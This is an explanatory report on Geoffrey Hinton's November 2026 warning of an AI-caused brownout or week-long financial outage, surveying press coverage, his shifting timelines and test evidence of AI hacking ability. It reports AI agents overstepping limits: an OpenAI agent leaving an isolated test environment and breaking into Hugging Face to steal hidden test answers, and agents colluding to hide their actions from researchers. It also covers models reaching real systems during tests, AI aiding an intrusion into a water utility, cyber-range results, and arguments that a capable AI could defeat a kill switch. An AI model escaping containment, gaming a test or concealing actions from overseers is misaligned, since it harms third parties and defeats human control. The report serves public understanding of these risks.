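# Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 warning of AI-caused power cuts and a week-long financial outage

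## What Hinton said in November 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current artificial intelligence (AI). In an interview that the Guardian published on 3 November 2026, he predicted an AI disaster later that year or in 2027, and likened it to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine. His two examples were an attack on the electricity supply that causes a "massive brownout" and an event that takes the financial system down for a week. He thought people would recover, but that most world leaders would finally take the dangers of AI seriously. The wording here comes from other outlets' reports of the interview, not from the Guardian's own page. Those reports quote a few sentences, paraphrase the rest, and sometimes differ.

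### Hinton's career

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns from examples. A training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and repeatedly makes small changes to the connections until the errors are small. Hinton did his pioneering work on these networks at the University of Toronto, where he is now professor emeritus. One of his students there, Ilya Sutskever, became a leading scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Hinton went to work for Google in 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), and later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

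Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). The next year he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Fortune (2024) called him "a walking paradox" the week of the award, because the discovery that won him the prize had become his chief worry. By the autumn of 2026 he was raising this concern with politicians. On 16 September he attended a closed meeting at the US Capitol, and he warned afterwards that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI.

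Hinton is an authority on how AI systems learn and what they may come to do. He is not a power engineer or a banker, so his forecasts of power cuts and a financial outage need support from other people's evidence.

### Four terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. A chatbot just answers a question, while an agent works out what its goal requires first, does it, and checks the result before continuing. Hinton drew this contrast in a January 2025 interview with the British radio station LBC, on which Université Paris 1 (2025) based a teaching handout. One of his examples was an agent that places orders online. He compared an agent's intermediate goals to those of a traveller, who must first get to an airport, and he worried that more control over its surroundings would be a useful intermediate goal for an agent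 with almost any task.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or equipment that lets an intruder do things the owner did not intend. It may be a programming mistake, or something as simple as a device that still accepts its factory password. The manufacturer can publish a fix, but the flaw remains on each machine until its owner installs the fix.

Both of Hinton's examples, power cuts and a week-long financial outage, are failures of *critical infrastructure*, the systems a society cannot do without for long. These include electricity, water, payments and communications, and they depend on one another. For example, a card terminal needs power, and the engineers who restore power need working telephones.

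*Operational technology* means the computers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office and business systems. At a power company, the business systems send out bills, while the operational systems open and close the switches on the lines. Copying the customer records doesn't give an intruder a way to turn off the lights. Most of a bank's work, by contrast, is keeping records and sending messages, so the two halves of the forecast concern rather different kinds of computer.

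### The forecast as the reports quote it

The fullest English quotations are in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton said, adding that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Taken literally, the first sentence gives a forecast window from 3 November 2026 to 31 December 2027, a little under fourteen months.

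Landymore quotes only a few words of the electricity example, an attack that "causes a massive brownout" (a drop in voltage or a partial loss of supply). "We could recover from it," Hinton said, but it would make "them sit up and take notice". The interviewer evidently asked who "they" were. The question appears in Szily (2026), *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas*, a report on the Hungarian site 444. Landymore gives the answer in English as "world leaders other than Trump". Hinton had already criticized Trump's grasp of AI and Trump's opposition to government safeguards, as IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) reported three weeks earlier.

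The week-long financial outage is less well documented, because it is available only in paraphrase. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes a separate event that could take the financial system offline for a week. Szily also reports a week, as does the Danish journalist Madsen (2026) in *AI-godfather slår alarm*. So do two weaker summaries, the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026) and 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), which a user uploaded to the Chinese portal. Five outlets in five languages are unlikely to have invented the same length of time, so Hinton very probably did speak of a week. But all five worked from the same interview, so their agreement cannot establish his exact words.

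According to Madsen, Hinton also pointed to a forerunner from the previous summer, when OpenAI's systems, acting on their own during a safety test, gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. Hinton compared the incident with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, seven years before Chernobyl.

### Where the reports differ

Seven reports, including TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* (2026), each describe the two examples differently.

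| Report | Electricity | Finance | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Massive brownout after an attack on a grid | Financial system offline for a week | Separate events |
| Landymore | "Massive brownout" after an attack on energy generation | World financial system down for an extended period | The first causes the second |
| Szily | Worldwide power cut | Hack that collapses the global payment system for a week | Alternatives |
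| Madsen | Power suddenly disappears | Banks out of action for a week | Alternatives |
| TechRadar | Massive brownouts | Shutdown of global financial systems | Alternatives |
| 凤凰网 | Large, long power cut | Global financial system at a standstill for a week | Alternatives |
| InternetUA | Power stations stop, long outages | Financial sector at a standstill for a week | Alternatives |

Only Landymore describes the events as a chain, in which a brownout takes down the world financial system "or power grids". A brownout is already a disturbance of a power grid, so he seems to have merged two examples into one, and the other six reports make that the more likely explanation. The difference affects how probable the forecast is. Either event alone would bear Hinton out if he meant two alternatives, but a chain would require the first event to happen and cause the second, which is less likely. A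 severe power cut would stop many payments, so a chain is plausible, but there is little evidence that Hinton described one.

Some reports also overstate the electricity event. The only word for it that they attribute to Hinton is "brownout", but Futurism's headline has "Blackout" in quotation marks, which would mean a complete loss of supply. Madsen asks readers to imagine the power vanishing. Only Szily describes the power cut as worldwide, which would take many separate attacks because no single grid serves the whole world.

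It is less clear whether Hinton meant a global financial outage. Landymore, Szily, TechRadar and 凤凰网 all describe it as global, each in their own words, while EconoTimes, Madsen and InternetUA do not. It is also unclear whether he meant that a payment system, the banks or the financial system would stop. A country could lose its payment system for some days while its banks and financial system kept working to some degree.

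Some summaries of the interview mention frozen bank accounts, but none of these seven reports attributes that detail to Hinton, so there is no good reason to count it as part of his forecast. According to SemiWiki's summary of earlier remarks, he spreads his savings across several banks in case of a hack, but that is a personal precaution rather than a prediction about a particular year.

### What the coverage does not contain

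No report gives a probability. The English quotation has "we'll see", and Madsen's Danish is equally definite. EconoTimes softens this to an incident that "could occur", and the verb in Szily's Hungarian quotation also means that the disaster may come. The direct English wording is the best evidence, so Hinton seems to have predicted the disaster outright and used "may" only about whether people would pay attention. Even so, someone who says "we'll see" in conversation can mean anything from "more likely than not" to near certainty. Hinton was more guarded in an earlier interview, the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said that "nobody really knows what's going to happen".

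Hinton's warning does not specify a country. EconoTimes illustrates its article with an AI-generated picture of power lines on Tenerife, but the article mentions the island only because Hinton had spoken at a conference there on 20 October.

The reports do not name an attacker, and they disagree on whether there would be a human one. 凤凰网 describes hackers using AI and expressly rules out a machine revolt. Landymore allows for AI systems acting on their own as well as under the direction of "nefarious actors", and InternetUA also mentions both possibilities. The forecast might therefore concern an AI-enabled attack, which people direct and AI helps to carry out, or an agent-initiated attack, which an AI agent begins without being asked. Hinton's quoted remarks do not settle which he meant. His comparison with the Hugging Face incident suggests that he had the second kind at least partly in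 mind, though this is an inference.

The coverage does not identify the type of equipment, the vulnerability or the sequence of steps that an attack would involve. The reported target also varies, from a grid in EconoTimes to energy generation in Landymore and power stations in InternetUA. These are different places to attack, with different operational technology. Szily describes the financial example as a hack, whereas EconoTimes calls it only an "incident", which could also mean an unintentional breakdown.

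The reports describe size only as "massive". They give no number of households without power, no cost and no deaths, and the only figure for either event is the financial outage's duration of one week. Hinton's own words give no duration for the brownout, though 凤凰网 and InternetUA describe the power cuts as long. Anyone scoring the forecast at the start of 2028 will have to decide how large a brownout counts, how much of the financial system must stop, and how much of the work AI must have done.

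### The label "doomer", and the interview with Channel 4 News

Hinton told the Guardian that he was not a "doomer", which Szily defines as someone who thinks AI will necessarily wipe out humanity. Szily reports that Hinton still believes AI could bring a bright future. EconoTimes quotes him on the "radical abundance" that AI might create, alongside his fears of unemployment and widening inequality. He thought that people might know within ten years, possibly sooner, whether the risks were manageable. He also said that humanity might have been better off never developing the technology. According to Madsen, he said that the heads of the big AI companies understood the dangers and preferred to make money. He wanted much stricter safety requirements, and independent checks before companies release their most advanced systems.

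Hinton repeated the warning later that month to Channel 4 News, the British television programme. The same comparison appears in the headline of Siobhan Kennedy's report, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), published on 20 November. Kennedy also asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he replied that there was "a significant chance of that". His answer is compatible with his refusal to be called a doomer if a doomer is someone who thinks the outcome is settled, though there is some tension between the two. He told her that people could still do many things to prevent it, and that they were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to live alongside a superintelligent AI.

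## Why he chose electricity and banking, and why so soon

No report quotes Hinton explaining why he picked electricity and banking. The closest he came to giving a reason for the date was mentioning, in the same interview, the hacking by AI agents in the summer of 2026. He had talked in interviews about attacks on banks since at least April 2025, but apparently not about attacks on power grids. Any further explanation of the targets or the date is inference.

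### The fear about Canadian banks

In April 2025 Hinton told Brook Silva-Braga of the American broadcaster CBS that he expected AI to be very good at designing cyberattacks. He no longer thought Canadian banks were safe, though he considered them about as safe as banks get, and he "wouldn't be at all surprised" if a cyberattack took one down "over the next 10 years". He had therefore spread his money over three banks, the main practical step he had taken because of his worries about AI. My Money Blog, a personal finance site, reproduces this part of the transcript.

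When Silva-Braga asked what "take down" meant, Hinton described a theft in which an attacker gets into a bank and sells the shares it holds for a customer, and the money is gone. He went through the case more carefully that June on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, which The Singju Post transcribed. He thought a bank's collapse alone should not hurt the customer, because the shares still belong to the customer. If the attacker has sold them, he said, the bank might have to pay compensation but would by then be bust, though he admitted he was unsure of this.

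A week-long outage of the financial system differs from the theft, which harms one bank's customers through a sale they never ordered. In an outage, people may keep everything they own, but they cannot pay or receive money. Hinton's precaution of keeping accounts at three banks helps only against the theft, since an outage would stop all three at once. In 2025 he evidently expected the other two to survive, because he said that if one Canadian bank went down, the others would "get a lot more serious". His November 2026 forecast follows the same logic, but with world leaders reacting instead of banks. He may have carried the idea over, though he has not said so.

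Hinton's concern about banks was part of a wider worry about cyberattacks. In an interview for the Nobel Prize website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he listed cyberattacks by "bad actors" among the urgent, short-term risks of AI. On The Diary of a CEO he said that cyberattacks had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because AI made phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) easier. He gave no source for the figure. He also pointed out that an AI is patient enough to search 100 million lines of code for known weaknesses. At a Toronto event in mid-2025 he said that AI agents would find "creative new ways" of getting people's passwords, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, shared the stage and disagreed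 with him about how large the risks were and what form they would take.

### No earlier warning about power grids

A targeted search found no remark by Hinton about power grids from before November 2026, though he may have made one. The closest is in TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*, which paraphrases the CBS interview as saying that hackers with AI become more effective against "banks, hospitals, and infrastructure". Infrastructure could include electricity, but the word may be TechRadar's own.

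A Global News article comparing Hinton's views with those of the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt includes a warning from Steinhardt that could easily be mistaken for Hinton's. Steinhardt thought the world was not far from "Russia taking down the power grid in L.A. or something", and expected that critical infrastructure and even emergency services could become targets by 2030. Hinton may well have met the idea there or elsewhere. His banking example dates back a year and a half, but no earlier use of his electricity example is known. He may have just picked a vivid case in conversation, so the details of the brownout deserve less weight than the general claim.

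### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced an attack on it that was "different from anything we had handled before". An autonomous AI system had carried it out through many thousands of separate actions. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the attacker was its own agent. The company had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit known vulnerabilities. For the test it had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent left an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test.

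The known damage was small. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, reported that the agent reached several login credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered the public models that people download, but was still checking whether it had touched customers' data. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It conceded that it needed better protections and monitoring during tests, and had to improve the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend.

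Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the many headlines saying that the agent had "gone rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, though he said it cheated to do so. He thought the attack stood out because the agent combined several vulnerabilities and kept going into a live system, not because it invented a new kind of hacking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside OpenAI's intentions, and not a model with malicious aims of its own. He said breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

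The two men disagree mostly about a word, and Hinton's argument doesn't depend on it. When Hinton discussed the case in September, he said that the main concern of present AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). That is close to Woodward's reading, but Hinton also said that the agents had worked together and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. If so, "cheating" is a fair description of what they did, though it offers little reassurance.

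The case therefore gives Hinton limited support. It is evidence that agents can start attacks, but not much evidence about whether such attacks can cause a brownout. OpenAI's staff asked for a hacking exercise, but nobody asked for a break-in at Hugging Face, so the agent initiated that attack, and it needed no malice to do so. However, it only copied data from a software company whose service kept running. It did not touch a power company's operational technology or stop a payment system, and it was working with its usual safeguards loosened.

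The stronger evidence for "soon" is that AI models broke into systems repeatedly. Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI* that Anthropic, another leading AI company, disclosed similar break-ins by its models in the same month, and that Meta disclosed one on 5 August. OpenAI disclosed further hacks in late September, and Ma notes that some happened after it had added safeguards. Landymore says the targets included government systems. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had now become capable enough for a failed test to spill over into real systems.

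### From ten years to about one

| When Hinton spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A cyberattack takes down one Canadian bank | Within ten years |
| June 2025 | AI creates kinds of cyberattack that no person ever thought of | Perhaps 2030 |
| August 2026 | "Lots of nasty cyberattacks" | No date |
| September 2026 | Congress runs out of time to impose safety measures | Perhaps one year |
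| November 2026 | A massive brownout, or a week without the financial system | End of 2027 |

The five rows do not all estimate the same thing. In June 2025 Hinton was partly repeating the view of people "who know a lot", and the September remark concerned legislation. The first and last rows can also both be true, because an event that would not surprise someone within ten years may happen in the second year.

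Even so, he had become much more alarmed. Suppose, for illustration, that "wouldn't be at all surprised" meant a 50 per cent chance over ten years, spread evenly over the months. The chance in any fourteen months would then be 1 − 0.5^(14/120), or about 8 per cent. Since Hinton expected AI to keep improving, his figure for the early years should have been lower still. In November 2026 he said "we'll see" an event much larger than the failure of one bank. The later forecast is broader, covering any country and at least two kinds of disaster, which explains part of the change but could hardly account for all of it.

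Hinton was already surprised by the speed of AI in his April 2025 interview, when he gave the ten-year figure, so that surprise alone doesn't explain the change. CBS (2025) quotes him as saying then that AI had evolved "even faster" than he thought, and Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, adds that he cited AI agents. Something later must have changed his view, and the incidents of summer 2026 are the obvious candidate. In June 2025 he said that "all of the short term risks" came from people misusing AI, but by August 2026 he expected AI systems themselves to show "more and more ability to escape control".

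He made that second remark to CNN at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas, where he called the break-ins "somewhat scary". Egan reports that Hinton expects more attacks because a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is a stronger reason to expect a successful attack somewhere than to expect a huge one, because an intruder who gets into one power company or bank still has to turn that into a large and lasting failure. Hinton also stressed on the same panel that the future was "very uncertain", a caution missing from the words quoted in November.

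Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged the closed Capitol meeting of 16 September for senators of both parties. According to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), the other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. So the break-in was fresh in Hinton's mind when he gave his one-year warning after the meeting. The same week he told CNN that a "kill switch" for AI would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). A year earlier, on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he had explained that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk people out of pressing the button or interfere with the machinery behind it. Both arguments are about AI more intelligent than people, so they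 don't support a date as early as 2027.

The nuclear comparison can't explain Hinton's timing either, since Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island. He also wasn't the first to apply it to that summer's events. The News International had already quoted a commentator who called them a "mini-Chernobyl" moment for Washington.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar date for a smaller event. It thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure before 2028, EconoTimes reported on the day the interview appeared. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and most such attacks do not cause power cuts. There is no sign that Hinton relied on this warning.

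### What he thinks of the companies' motives

Hinton also gave a reason for expecting the companies not to prevent a disaster. EconoTimes reports that he linked the dangers partly to their competition for technological supremacy and market share. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that he accused company heads of knowing the dangers and preferring money, and that he named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models. He presented this as his opinion.

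Hinton had made this complaint before, but it had become more personal. In April 2025 he criticised the big companies for lobbying against regulation when there was "hardly any", and said they should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports that CBS News asked the companies what share they actually spent, and none gave a number. That June, on The Diary of a CEO, he blamed the system, saying that the law obliges companies to maximise profit. This overstates the law, which generally leaves directors considerable discretion. A month later he called Musk and Zuckerberg "oligarchs" on the One Decision podcast. In August 2026 he said that companies investing in AI had a vested interest in telling the public that it would not go rogue.

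The first half of his charge, that these men know the risks, is easy to support for Musk and Altman, who have voiced similar worries in public. The second half, about their priorities, is harder to establish. In September 2026 Altman said that competition should not be an excuse for recklessness, and both OpenAI and SpaceX, Musk's company, backed Anthropic's call to slow development of the most advanced models. Hinton considered this better than nothing but insufficient. Statements of support commit a company to little, so they do not refute him, but he has offered no direct evidence of anyone's private priorities.

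The profit motive cannot explain why Hinton shortened his timescale, because the companies wanted profit just as much in April 2025, when he was talking about ten years. It may explain why he thinks only a disaster will bring about change.

### Reasons that can only be inferred

Hinton has not said why he chose electricity and banking over other examples. He may have chosen them because computers run both systems, nearly everyone depends on them, and a failure would be obvious at once but possible to repair.

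The first feature does little to explain the choice, because computers also run hospitals, telephone networks, waterworks and air traffic control, and hospitals were on TechRadar's list in 2025. Dependence explains somewhat more, because almost everyone uses electricity and money on a given day, while most people don't need a hospital or an aeroplane. But people also depend on water and communications every day, so dependence alone cannot explain the choice.

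The third feature has the best support, because Hinton came close to stating it. He said people could recover and the event would make leaders take notice. This feature also separates his two examples from the other dangers he listed on The Diary of a CEO. A virus designed with AI could kill people, which can't be reversed. Corrupted elections and online echo chambers do their damage gradually, and people can argue for years about whether AI was responsible. A power cut or a frozen payment system is sudden and undeniable, though proving AI caused it could take much longer.

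The same feature would explain why Hinton's example changed from theft in 2025 to an outage in 2026. Customers might not notice for some time that an attacker had sold their shares, and the loss might be permanent. If nobody could pay for food for a week, every government would notice on the first day, and the outage would end. If this inference is right, Hinton chose his examples at least partly for their effect on politicians, and not because he had compared the weak points of different industries. His choice of electricity and banking would then not be evidence that these two systems are the most likely to fail.

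## What part AI would play in an attack, and what it can do now

AI could cause an outage of the kind Hinton predicted in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. Testers know a lot about how well AI breaks into office networks, much less about how well it handles industrial equipment, and very little about how well it does when skilled defenders try to stop it.

### Four meanings of "caused by AI"

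In an *AI-enabled attack*, people direct the attack and AI helps. This happened in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder had got into the utility's office computers and told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to explore the network. According to *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the operational technology and singled it out as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no interest in such equipment. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked.

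In an *agent-initiated attack*, an AI agent attacks without any person having asked it to, as OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that agents in one of its hacking tests went well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests as a result. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds Google to the companies whose models reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In all these cases someone had asked the agent to hack something, so an agent that attacked a power company while doing ordinary office work would be a clearer example, but Martin lists no such incident.

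An *operating mistake* involves no attacker. For example, a large bank might let an AI system block suspicious payments, and after an update the system might block most of the genuine ones too. Most customers' payments would then fail, even though no money was missing.

In a *faulty repair*, AI finds flaws in software, people hurry to fix them, and a fix breaks something. Martin reports two everyday examples from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): a software fix that cuts off remote access for staff, and a new security rule that stops part of the business from working. According to the Associated Press, the US director of national intelligence blamed hurried repairs of this sort for one of the November 2026 outages, at the National Security Agency.

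Hinton's electricity example is an attack, so only an attack enabled by AI or started by an AI agent would match it. His financial example could also result from an operating mistake or a faulty repair, if EconoTimes was right to call it an "incident".

### When AI is a cause and when it is only a tool

One way to tell whether AI caused an outage or was only a tool is to ask whether the outage would have happened without AI. An outage from an attack started by an AI agent would not have. An outage from an operating mistake usually would not have either, unless the person or older program that used to do the job would have made the same mistake. The answer is less clear for a faulty repair, because without AI somebody might have found the flaw years later and repaired it without rushing, or a criminal might have found it first.

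It is difficult to say whether AI is a cause of an AI-enabled attack or only a tool, and at Monterrey the answer differs between steps. The intruder was using well-known techniques to steal data from several Mexican government bodies, and might have managed that without AI, only more slowly. But Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack operational technology or knew much about it, so the attempt on the industrial server probably depended on Claude. If that attempt had stopped the water, AI would have been a cause as well as a tool, though the intruder would still have been to blame.

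NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale. If so, AI could be only a tool in most attacks and still be the reason there are so many. Suppose AI triples the number of serious attempts on power companies, and each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Two-thirds of the successful attacks would then not have happened without AI, but nobody could tell which ones. An investigator might reasonably call any one of them an ordinary attack in which the criminals had some help from AI.

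Investigators may not know whether the attackers used AI. Dragos could describe the Monterrey case in detail only because researchers had recovered more than 350 of the attacker's files. In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted the water systems of dozens of small American towns. On 17 August the Chinese trade site CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI in those attacks (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026). Three days later, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described AI-generated malware hitting American energy, water and agriculture. The two reports may concern different attacks, but a brownout in 2027 could easily leave the same doubt about AI's role.

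### Simulated attacks on a company and on industrial controls

AISI tests models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that experts build for practice attacks. A tester gives the model a goal, network access and some software tools, then leaves it to work alone. The model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its score is how far it gets through the attack before reaching that limit.

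One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither measures how well AI can break in from outside.

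AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. By July the best American models were averaging 28.5 steps, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning one whose developer publishes the neural network for anyone to download and run. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps but finished the whole attack once.

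On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Despite its name, the range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, not an electricity supplier. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route that the designers left open on purpose, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's task was to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers.

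| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
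| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | The two best American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The bottom of the table shows a large jump in success at Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones that summer, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its successors from the same company succeeded every time they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold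 for a lot longer". AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them by experiment, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges.

The result has weaknesses, some of which AISI found itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own protections because it did not work well in the simulation. And it had disabled the safeguards meant to stop public versions of the models from doing this kind of work, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results. But AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results.

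AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete alone 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time for the best models' horizon, 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about eightfold (2^(14/4.7)) during the fourteen months of Hinton's forecast. AISI warns that the trend is neither a prediction nor a law. By May it could not measure the newest models properly, because they almost never failed its longest tasks, which take a human expert up to 12 hours.

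### Tests on industrial equipment

Unlike the work above, a test by the American consultancy Booz Allen involved moving physical equipment. In October 2026, it set AI agents to work on eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a break-in at the edge of the network to the part that controls equipment.

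The security company Frenos tested how well AI models plan attacks rather than carry them out. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them 2,520 times for a complete plan of attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent, and the best foreign open-weight model in 36 per cent. Frenos did not name any of the models, so the figures are hard to check or to compare with AISI's. A good plan may also fail on the actual equipment.

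Tests on individual devices provide similar evidence. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in these tests, Claude could help hackers develop attacks on the small computers that control machinery at water utilities.

Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they benefit when customers are alarmed. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but only a weak reason to doubt the general finding, because AISI has nothing to sell and its Cooling Tower results moved in the same direction.

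### Attacks by criminals and states

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers did not try to shut anything down.

The break-in at Monterrey was part of a larger campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The attacker stole a vast amount of government data and civilian records. Claude planned the intrusions and wrote the tools, including one program of 17,000 lines, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Dragos thought the techniques were ordinary but the speed was unusual. The attacker got working tools in hours, when they would traditionally have taken days or weeks. Claude and the GPT models were commercial products with safeguards, which evidently failed to stop this.

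CBINEWS reports that in early July 2026 attackers used a system of open-source AI agents, up to eight at a time, to break into government email, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They took data and login details. The report mentions no power cut, but the stolen login details might help someone cause one later.

By the autumn such tools were common enough for the NCSC to notice "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their own defences, running it on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.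 The tools were faster and more thorough than people and cheap to run, but the NCSC said they exploited no new kind of weakness and gave the typical attacker no new ability.

No attacker in these accounts used AI to take control of physical equipment. The Monterrey attempt came closest, and it got no further than a login page. Dragos concluded from its investigations that real attackers were not yet using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that the models gave them no new abilities specific to industrial systems. But Dragos based that judgement on an attack from January 2026, when the available models were much weaker than those of December.

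### Nobody fought back

The main objection to treating the test results as a forecast is that the simulated companies had no defenders. On The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system to respond to an intruder. At a real company, someone who noticed the intrusion in the second of those fifteen hours could disconnect the machines. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate, though such systems would probably have helped an attacker.

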